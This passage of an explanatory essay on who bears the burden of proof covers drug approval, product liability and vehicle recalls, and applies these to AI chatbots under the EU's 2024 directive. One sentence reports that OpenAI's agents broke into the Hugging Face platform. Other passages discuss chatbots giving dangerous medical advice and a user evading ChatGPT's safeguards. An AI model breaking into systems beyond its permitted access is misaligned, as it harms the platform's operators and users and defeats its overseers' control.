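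Covis, which by then owned Makena, agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit but argued that it had tested the wrong women. About 61% of them were in Russia or Ukraine, and the placebo figures show that they were at much lower risk than the women in the first trial. The objection was reasonable, and accelerated approval was part of the cause, because few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo when a doctor could prescribe the drug. But if Makena worked mainly in high-risk women, some benefit should have appeared in high-risk groups within the trial. The FDA's statisticians found none in any group that the trial had specified in advance. Covis pointed instead to 87 women it had picked out afterwards, in an analysis that Covis itself called "hypothesis generating".

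The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and Covis got a three-day hearing two years later. Witten (2023) reports in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* that 13 of the 15 voting advisers concluded that the evidence did not show that Makena worked. Several of them also thought it did not show that the drug did not work. One said, "We just don't know." Another abstained because she could not say the drug was ineffective either. Witten, who chaired the hearing, accepted that the second trial had not proved Makena ineffective but still recommended withdrawing it.

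If the FDA had needed to prove that Makena didn't work, it might well have lost. The statute leaves a little room to argue that the FDA does need such proof, because it allows withdrawal if other evidence demonstrates that a drug "is not safe or effective". The FDA's regulation says "is not shown to be safe or effective", which is much easier to satisfy. The difference didn't matter for Makena, because the failure of the required trial was sufficient grounds for withdrawal.

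The FDA's leaders withdrew approval in April 2023. BioPharma Dive reported that they wrote that there was "an insufficient demonstration of effectiveness to balance any level of risk" and refused Covis's request for time to let current patients finish treatment. The known risks included blood clots and depression. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market. In every earlier case, the company had withdrawn the drug once the agency made its intention clear.

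Makena had been on sale for 12 years, including four after the company announced that the second trial had failed. Covis bore the burden of persuasion, but it benefited because the drug stayed on sale by default while the argument continued. Some doctors didn't wait for the decision, and Covis told the hearing that use had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication. Congress changed the rules for later drugs in December 2022, and the FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the agency grants accelerated approval.

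### What the regulator sees and what doctors see

A company can prove its case to the FDA and still give everyone else a misleading picture. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, measured the difference between the FDA's evidence and the published evidence for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each. When they couldn't find one, they asked the company.

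| FDA's conclusion | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's conclusion | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA knew the true figure was 38 out of 74, or 51%. Eleven articles conflicted with the agency's conclusions. In each case, the trial had failed on the main outcome chosen in advance, and the article presented a different result as the main one. Nine of the 11 left out the failed result.

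Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which measure the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so publication made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. The drugs still beat placebo on average, and the study gives no reason to think that the FDA approved them by mistake. It also doesn't prove that the companies hid the results, since journals may have rejected some papers. The count of unpublished trials may be a little high, because the researchers excluded articles that combined several trials.

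The FDA avoided this bias because companies had to register their trials with it and specify their methods before collecting the data. They then had to submit the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalysed. These rules did not require anyone to tell doctors the results. The FDA has also defended keeping much of what it receives confidential. Its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 3* rejects a suggestion that applicants index their confidential records so that outsiders could challenge the secrecy of particular ones.

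Congress addressed the gap separately. A 1997 law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, and a 2007 law required sponsors to register most trials after phase 1 and to post their results there, generally within a year of finishing. Fines can exceed $10,000 a day, but compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of 4,209 trials and had met the deadline for 41%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

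Publication seems to have improved for antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, looked at 30 trials of newer drugs. All 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones were published in agreement with the FDA. In the earlier study, only three of 36 non-positive trials were. The registration laws may have helped, but the numbers are small, and the industry may also have been responding to embarrassment over the earlier study. Eight of the 15 negative trials still went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form.

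### Did the burden keep good drugs away?

The case against this system is that patients can die waiting for a drug as well as from taking one, and deaths from waiting are harder to notice. A patient injured by an approved drug may appear on the news and testify to Congress, while a patient whom an unapproved drug would have saved usually never learns of it. An FDA official who worries about blame therefore has a reason to be too cautious.

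Proof is expensive. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) put the average cost of developing a new drug at $2.6 billion, including failures and the cost of tying up capital for years. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) found a median of about $1 billion. The first estimate relied on confidential company figures, which outsiders can't easily check, and the second on public accounts. Not all of the money is spent to satisfy the FDA, since a sensible company would run some trials anyway.

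In the early 1970s critics began to complain of a "drug lag", because several useful medicines had reached patients in Britain well before patients in the United States. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) supplied the best-known figures. American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman blamed the 1962 amendments for the fall and found little sign that they had saved patients much money on useless drugs.

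The amendments probably don't explain all of the fall in new drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in those years. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something else was also making drugs harder to find, although the larger American fall is consistent with regulation having a substantial effect. A count of new drugs also falls when an ineffective drug is kept off the market, which makes its absence look like a loss. In its review of products approved before 1962, the FDA had classified 1,051 of 3,443 as ineffective by 1984.

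The lag in approval times later disappeared. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in exchange the FDA agreed to review deadlines. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA typically finished reviewing new drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts, and that almost two-thirds of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first. Faster review may have made some approvals less safe, as Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times.

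These comparisons don't fully answer Peltzman, because they measure only how long the FDA takes to review an application. They leave out the years of trials before the application and the drugs never developed because of what Kaplow calls chilling. Other rich countries now require similar trials, so comparing them with the United States can't show how many drugs the requirement prevents. The old drug lag is a weak argument against the present FDA, but the possibility that expensive proof discourages useful research is still serious.

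### Why it works for drugs

Much of drug approval's success comes from features of medicines and of the agency that reviews them, so proposals for an FDA-like agency for AI need more than a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

The company and the regulator have to agree beforehand on what would count as success. For a heart drug, this might be fewer deaths within five years. Success was harder to define for Makena because nobody was sure that a later birth meant a healthier baby, and the FDA and its advisers disagreed about this before the second trial had finished. Approval also covers only a stated use in a stated group of patients. A doctor may prescribe the drug for something else, but the company's proof doesn't cover that use.

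The product must also stay the same. A tablet made next year contains the same molecule as the one tested in the trial, and the company needs the FDA's permission for important changes in how it makes the drug. Evidence about a drug can also apply to its generic versions. When the FDA (2023) withdrew its approval of Makena, it also withdrew approval of the eight generics that had relied on it.

Someone competent has to check the evidence. The FDA employs doctors and statisticians who can rerun a company's analysis from the raw data, and who know what the company promised to measure before it saw the results. Without these reviewers, an applicant could meet its burden of proof with the kind of articles that Turner and colleagues found. The company also needs a reason to pay for the trials. Patents and other exclusive rights let it earn the money back, and companies seldom run large trials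 of old, unpatented drugs for new uses.

Finally, a small trial has to reveal most of a drug's important risks before millions of people take it. A trial of 3,000 patients would probably miss an injury that affects one in 10,000, but that injury would harm about 500 people if five million took the drug. Companies must therefore keep reporting side effects to the FDA after approval, and injured patients may still have to go to court.

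## What must an injured person prove in a product liability case?

In both the United States and the European Union, a patient who sues over a drug's side effects must ordinarily prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If she cannot, the court will normally leave the loss with her. In drug approval, the burden is on the company, which cannot sell the drug unless it is shown to be safe.

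A claim can fail for lack of proof of the damage, the defect, or the link between them. After a house fire, the owner can easily prove the damage. But if the fire destroyed the heater she blames, she may never be able to prove that it was defective. Even if an investigator does find a wiring fault in the heater, she loses if the evidence suggests that the fire began with a candle in another room.

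A person injured by a product usually doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Most American states and all EU countries apply strict liability to manufacturers, which means a company must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if the company was careful. The injured person still has to prove what was wrong with the product, and the company usually knows more about that, just as it knows more about what happened inside the factory.

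### When the accident itself is evidence

The oldest way of helping such claimants comes from negligence law. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the window of a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He didn't know why it had fallen. The court let him win anyway, inferring negligence because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses when people handle them properly. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In its traditional American form, the claimant must show that such accidents rarely happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury.

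In most American states, the inference satisfies the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion with the claimant. The jury may infer negligence but doesn't have to, and the defendant only needs to raise enough doubt. Judges can err by telling jurors more than that. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeal court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose passenger was hurt when the bike tipped over, because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer his negligence unless he proved otherwise.

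*Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) applied the inference of negligence to a product. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it badly. Someone threw the pieces away, so nobody could examine them. The bottler no longer controlled the bottle, so she also had to show that nobody had damaged it since delivery. The California Supreme Court upheld her award, reasoning that either the bottle had a flaw that an inspection should have caught or the bottler had put in too much gas, and that both pointed to negligence.

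Justice Traynor agreed that she should win, but he would have made the manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product whether or not it had been careless. A manufacturer can rebut the inference of negligence with witnesses who describe its careful inspections, and an injured person can hardly contradict them because she doesn't know how the factory works. Traynor also argued that a manufacturer could insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while a single injury might ruin the person who suffered it. California adopted strict liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in an opinion Traynor wrote, and most other states followed.

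### Barker and the burden of defending a design

It is harder to tell whether a product is defective when it worked as the manufacturer intended than when it plainly failed, as an exploding bottle does. In the California Supreme Court case *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a construction site when it began to tip. He jumped out, and falling lumber hit him. Nothing on the loader had broken. Barker complained that Lull had designed it without features such as outriggers, arms that steady a machine on uneven ground.

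The court gave claimants two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

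This second method shifts the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. If Lull's engineers testified that outriggers would have made the loader too slow to be useful, and Barker's experts disagreed just as convincingly, Lull would lose. The court reasoned that the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters that the manufacturer knows best, which is the same reasoning behind the old railway timber case.

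A claimant under *Barker* needs fairly little evidence to make the manufacturer defend its design. In *Campbell v. General Motors Corp.* (1982), a bus passenger fell from her seat during a sharp turn and said there was no handrail within reach. She had no expert witness, and the trial judge ended her case before the jury could decide it. The California Supreme Court reversed because jurors could use their own experience to decide whether a handrail would have helped her. She did not have to design the handrail or work out its cost.

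Few other states have gone as far. Alaska and Hawaii adopted *Barker*'s shift, while Colorado adopted it in 1986 and abandoned it in 1992. Most states leave the burden of persuasion with the claimant, and many also require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed, as the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and lawyers, recommended in 1998. The best argument for the majority rule is that American claimants can already demand the manufacturer's files through discovery and hire an expert to read them. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Schaffer*. The argument is less persuasive when the injury is worth $50,000 and the expert costs $200,000, because few lawyers will take such a case.

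### Europe before the new directive

European claimants have usually had much less access to a company's files. The EU's 1985 product liability directive, a law that each member state must write into its own legislation, made manufacturers strictly liable but required the injured person to prove damage, defect and causation. It had no rule on disclosure. The EU's Court of Justice eased the burden of proof in two medical cases.

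In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the manufacturer had found that a seal in some of its pacemakers might gradually fail and drain the battery early, and that a switch in some of its implanted defibrillators might stick. German health insurers paid for operations to replace the devices and sued to recover the cost, but could not show that the particular devices surgeons removed would have failed. The court held that they didn't need to, because a court can treat every device in a series as defective if devices in that series have an abnormal potential to cause harm. The court took into account that patients' lives depended on these devices, so its reasoning applies less clearly to ordinary products such as toasters.

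*Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) concerned a Frenchman who developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis about a month after his last hepatitis B vaccination and later died. Medical research had not established that the vaccine caused the disease. His family relied on the timing, his previous good health, the absence of the disease in his family and a significant number of similar reports. The court ruled that a national judge may find defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. But a country could not make that finding automatic whenever certain facts were present, because that would reverse the burden of proof that the 1985 directive placed on the claimant.

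Critics worried that judges would mistake coincidence for causation. Suppose a million adults receive a vaccine, and one in 100,000 adults develops a disease in any given month. About ten of the million will fall ill within a month of their injection even if the vaccine is harmless, and the timing of each case will look suspicious. A list of similar reports doesn't solve this problem unless someone compares the number of reports with the number of cases expected by chance.

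### Software and court-ordered disclosure

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products that enter the market after 8 December 2026. Article 4 expressly includes software as a product. In Germany, the new rules cover apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). A company's free chatbot also counts, because the directive covers any commercial supply, paid or not. It exempts free and open-source software only when developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

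A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after its release. They can't call it defective just because a better version exists. Under Article 6, claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that was not for professional use. A user who lost his savings because a chatbot recommended a bad investment would have no claim under the directive.

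Article 10 keeps the ordinary rule that claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) justify the exceptions to this rule by stating that claimants are often at a "significant disadvantage" in access to information about how a product was made and how it works.

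The first remedy is disclosure. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. The court can also require the company to present complicated material in an understandable form. A defendant that shows it needs evidence from the claimant can request disclosure too.

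According to the recitals, a company may have to create new documents "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". For example, if a company has stored a million complaints without counting how many mention burns, a court could plausibly order it to count them. But the wording covers existing evidence, so it probably doesn't allow a court to order a new safety test.

### The five presumptions

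The second remedy is a set of rebuttable presumptions about defect and causation.

| What has to be established first | What the court then presumes | How the company might rebut it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | Prove by other evidence that the product was safe |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Show that the breach did not make the product unsafe |
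| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | Show that someone had tampered with the product |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Show that something else caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood |

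The directive gives the company a right to rebut all five, but it doesn't specify which methods the company can use or how convincing the rebuttal must be. The methods in the last column are only examples.

Non-disclosure is the simplest case. Say a court orders a scooter company to produce its brake tests and the company refuses. The injured rider no longer has to prove that the brakes were defective, but he still has to prove his injury and show that brake failure, rather than a wet road, caused it. The fourth presumption may help him, because crashing into the car in front is a typical result of defective brakes.

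An injured person who relies on a breach of safety requirements must identify a rule that protects against the relevant danger. If someone's scooter failed to stop, a missing recycling label would not help his claim. A missing data recorder might help if the law required one, because the recitals expressly include products that lack a legally required means of logging how they operate. This gives companies a reason to keep records, even though those records could later be used against them.

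The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, which is close to what happened to Escola. Her jury could reject the inference of negligence, whereas a European court must presume the defect unless the company rebuts it.

The fifth presumption matters most for AI. The claimant has to argue that proof would be excessively difficult but doesn't have to prove that difficulty. Under the recitals, a claimant in a case about an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its characteristics make causation hard to establish. She must also show that a defect, or the causal link, is "likely".

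How much that concession helps her depends on where she sues. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, which takes much more than a bare probability, so needing to show only that a defect is likely could make a real difference. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so an Irish claimant gains almost nothing if "likely" means anything above 50%. The directive doesn't give a figure, and the EU's legislators said in the recitals that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof.

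### Defences and later updates

Even if the product was defective and caused the harm, a company can escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. The most important defence here is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own failure to look. This removes some of the reward for ignorance that Wagner described, although a company may still benefit if nobody has developed a suitable test.

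If a product stays under the manufacturer's control, such as a model that runs on the company's own servers, the test is what people could have discovered at any time while the manufacturer had control. An AI developer might honestly say that nobody could have predicted a strange failure on the day of release, but that argument becomes much weaker once users have posted several dozen examples of the failure online.

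The company also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release if the defect came from software within the company's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. But the directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, and a company isn't responsible if the owner failed to install one.

### The deadline and the state of national law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. The original directive covered products that entered the market "after 9 December", while the old law covered those that entered it before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the directive's cutoff to 8 December.

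Many countries were late in preparing. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished preparing by late summer 2026. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry had produced a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

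Delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself bind private companies. National judges must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute. A person injured by an AI product in a country that missed the deadline may therefore have fewer rights than someone with the same injury in Germany.

The national laws may also differ in substance, although the directive generally forbids both stricter and weaker rules. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make the fifth presumption easier to use. Finland will also keep, as the directive allows, its long-standing rule that a company is liable even for defects nobody could have discovered.

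### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault. It argued in 2022 that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI could make it difficult or prohibitively expensive for victims to prove what someone had done wrong. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even to someone who had not yet sued. A defendant that disobeyed would have faced a rebuttable presumption that it had breached its duty of care, according to *AI Liability*, an analysis by the think tank cep. The proposal also included a "presumption of causality", which EUbusiness' *AI Liability Directive* (2022) describes as relieving victims from explaining in detail how a particular fault had led to their damage.

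The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted a law that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force, and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation".

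The new product liability directive already covers injuries from defective AI in much the same way as injuries from defective chargers, so other examples show its gaps better than Van Sparrentak's charger. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes businesses such as Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer of 2026. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which might exclude some harm from an experimental model. And the directive doesn't compensate people for discrimination or purely financial loss. Victims in these situations must rely on national law, usually without the new presumptions.

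Kokalari's point about unfinished rules is a reasonable argument for waiting, because nobody yet knows how well the AI Act and the new directive will work together. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators supervise and fine companies, and a fine doesn't compensate the victim. Opinion also didn't divide strictly along party lines. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, named the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who saw gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

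### The 40 examples in court

The critic who collected 40 examples of dangerous advice can't use product liability law, because the model hasn't injured her. But suppose one of the examples came from a man taking blood thinners to prevent a stroke. He read in the model's output that he could safely stop taking them for a month. He did, and he had a stroke.

He has the transcript, so he can prove what the model told him. Causation is harder to prove, because some people have strokes even while taking their medicine. If the monthly risk for someone like him is one in 1,000 with the drug and three in 1,000 without it, then two of every three strokes among people who stop are due to stopping. The probability that stopping caused his stroke is therefore 67%, which is enough for an American civil court if the jury also believes that he stopped because of the model's advice. If the risk without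 the drug were only 1.5 in 1,000, the probability would be 33%, and he would probably lose even if the model was defective.

In California, if the court treats the model as a product, he would next have to show that its design helped cause the injury. The developer might reply that one bad answer is a random error and not part of the design. The other 39 examples would help him answer that argument, especially if several involved medicines, because they suggest a recurring weakness. He would probably also need an expert, because jurors know much less about language models than about products like handrails.

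If he succeeded, the developer would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Its 10,000 clean test transcripts would be some evidence, though a large graded sample from its usage logs would be much better. The developer would also have to address safer designs. Suppose a filter would have blocked 90% of dangerous answers about medicines but also 5% of harmless ones. The developer could argue that those harmless answers would have helped more people than the filter protected, but it would need evidence. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the man would win.

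In most other states, he would have to prove all this himself. His expert might need to show that such a filter was feasible and would have stopped this answer. That is difficult without access to the model, and obtaining AI evidence through discovery presents other problems.

If the developer released the model after 8 December 2026, the transcript and his medical records would probably make the claim plausible enough for disclosure under the new European rules. He could ask for the internal tests, the records of the other 39 conversations, and an account of which model versions produced them. He could use *Boston Scientific* to help argue that a weakness other users found is evidence about the model he used, because they all used copies of the same software. The developer might answer that it had changed the model between those conversations and his.

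If the developer refused a disclosure order, the court would presume that the model was defective. If the developer complied, the injured person could still seek that presumption by arguing that the model had obviously malfunctioned. Telling a patient that he can safely stop an essential medicine seems like an obvious malfunction, but the developer could reply that everybody knows chatbots sometimes make mistakes and that it warned users to check medical advice. The injured person might also look for a breach of a safety rule, though the 40 examples alone would not show that any particular rule applied.

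Otherwise he would need to argue that proving the defect was excessively difficult and show that a defect was likely. The 40 examples would help, but how much depends on how many conversations they came from. If the failure rate was tiny, they would be weak evidence that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, although a deadly enough error might suffice even then. The developer has the logs, so the man could ask the court to make it disclose the total number of conversations. Once he had established a defect, the court could presume causation if a stroke was the kind of damage typically consistent with that defect.

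### Injury suits against chatbot companies

The first important American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the service's design had made him dependent on a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to verify users' ages, rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

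That ruling concerned what the mother could try to prove, and it doesn't bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others before trial, so no jury decided whether the evidence was persuasive.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California, where they can rely on *Barker* if the court treats ChatGPT as a product. They had his conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safety measures, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it.

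Both sides' numbers could be accurate, but they come from one user's history, so they don't show how often ChatGPT helped or harmed other people in distress. A jury would want to know that when weighing the design's risks against its benefits, and OpenAI is in a far better position than the parents to find out. But even under *Barker*, the parents must first show that the design was a substantial cause of their son's death. This may be the hardest part of their case, because suicide usually has several causes.

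More families sued OpenAI in November 2025, and states have brought enforcement suits under different rules. It remains unsettled whether a chatbot's answers are part of a product's design, because American courts have traditionally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. The classic example is a mushroom guide that misidentifies a poisonous species. Unlike a book's publisher, a chatbot company can monitor and interrupt each conversation, which makes a claim about missing safeguards easier to separate from a claim about words.

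### Benavides v. Tesla

A case about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed under the driver's supervision, reached a verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

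McGee settled. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026), and argued at trial that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. For Tesla's share, the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, CBT News reports. Florida doesn't use *Barker*'s shift, so the plaintiffs won while bearing the burden of persuasion.

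They could do so partly because they obtained data that Tesla held. A car's crash data can show what its cameras and software detected before the impact, which helps establish whether the system should have warned the driver or braked. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. The judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. The jury also heard evidence about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, so we can't know how it would have decided without the data. But the right to demand evidence would have helped the plaintiffs much less if they had been unable to check Tesla's answer.

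Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

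Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla has settled other cases, including one over another Autopilot death in September 2026. A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial and appeal would, but it usually ends the case before a jury decides whether the product was defective. The cars stay on the road unless the company or a regulator acts.

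## Who must prove that a vehicle should be recalled?

The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* made Tesla pay for part of the harm from one crash, but it didn't require the company to change any cars. In the United States, requiring such changes is the job of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which bears the burden of proving that a vehicle has a safety defect. If it can't prove this, the vehicle stays on the road.

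The government must prove that a vehicle should be recalled, although the manufacturer has more information. American law partly offsets this disadvantage by letting the government prove some defects without explaining their cause, and by requiring manufacturers to report crashes and complaints before anyone has proved a defect.

### Certification without approval

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards NHTSA sets for things such as brakes and seat belts. They can then start selling the vehicles, and the agency can check compliance afterwards.

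On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a few of its driverless Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The cars have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit of the data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla had relied on treating some federal safety standards as inapplicable. Tesla could carry passengers during the audit, whereas a drug company would have to resolve such questions before its first sale.

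A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so the Act also covers safety defects. A manufacturer that determines its vehicle has such a defect must notify the owners, and must inform NHTSA within five working days. Since 1974, it has also had to repair the vehicle free, replace it or refund the price. The weakness is that these duties begin with the company's own decision that a defect exists. The government can argue that the company should have recognised the defect sooner, but it must prove that too.

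### From a complaint to a court order

An investigation may begin with drivers' complaints, a manufacturer's reports, a crash in the news or a petition from the public. The case can go through six stages if the company doesn't agree to a recall along the way.

| Stage | What happens | Who has to show what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA reviews the reports and questions the company | The company must answer and hand over records |
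| Engineering analysis | NHTSA runs tests and compares similar vehicles | NHTSA builds its case, and the company must keep answering |
| Recall request | NHTSA asks the company to recall the vehicles | The company can refuse without proving anything |
| Initial decision | NHTSA publishes its findings and hears objections | NHTSA must present its evidence, and the company may rebut it |
| Order | NHTSA makes a final decision that a defect exists | NHTSA must justify the decision |
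| Lawsuit | The government sues if the company disobeys | The government must persuade the court |

The possibility of a lawsuit matters even in cases that never reach court, because a judge would hold a fresh trial instead of deferring to NHTSA's findings. The government would have to show that a defect is more likely than not. With drugs, the FDA only has to raise serious doubts about safety before the company must prove again that its product is safe.

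A company that thinks it could win at trial can therefore resist a recall for a long time. In 2023 ARC Automotive refused NHTSA's request to recall 67 million airbag inflators. The agency published an initial decision that September and held a public meeting in October, but in the summer of 2024 it was still inviting comments on a revised version.

### The Wheels case

The main rule on proving a defect comes from Judge Leventhal (1975) in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, usually called *Wheels*. GM had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke suddenly. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an injury to the government in 1968. GM said it had records of 53 failures and blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers. It agreed to replace the wheels on trucks with campers or other special bodies, but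 refused an order to notify the remaining owners of a defect. The government sued in 1970.

The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners describing 436 wheel failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner known to have reported one. GM had installed 810,000 of these wheels, so even the higher figure was about one failure per 540 wheels. GM didn't deny that a significant number had broken, but it argued that the government had to show failures in trucks loaded within the specified limits.

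The trial judge held that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. The appeal court found this too harsh on GM, and GM's own definition too lenient. It held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including misuse a manufacturer should expect. A "significant" number is one that is more than trivial, and it depends partly on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety.

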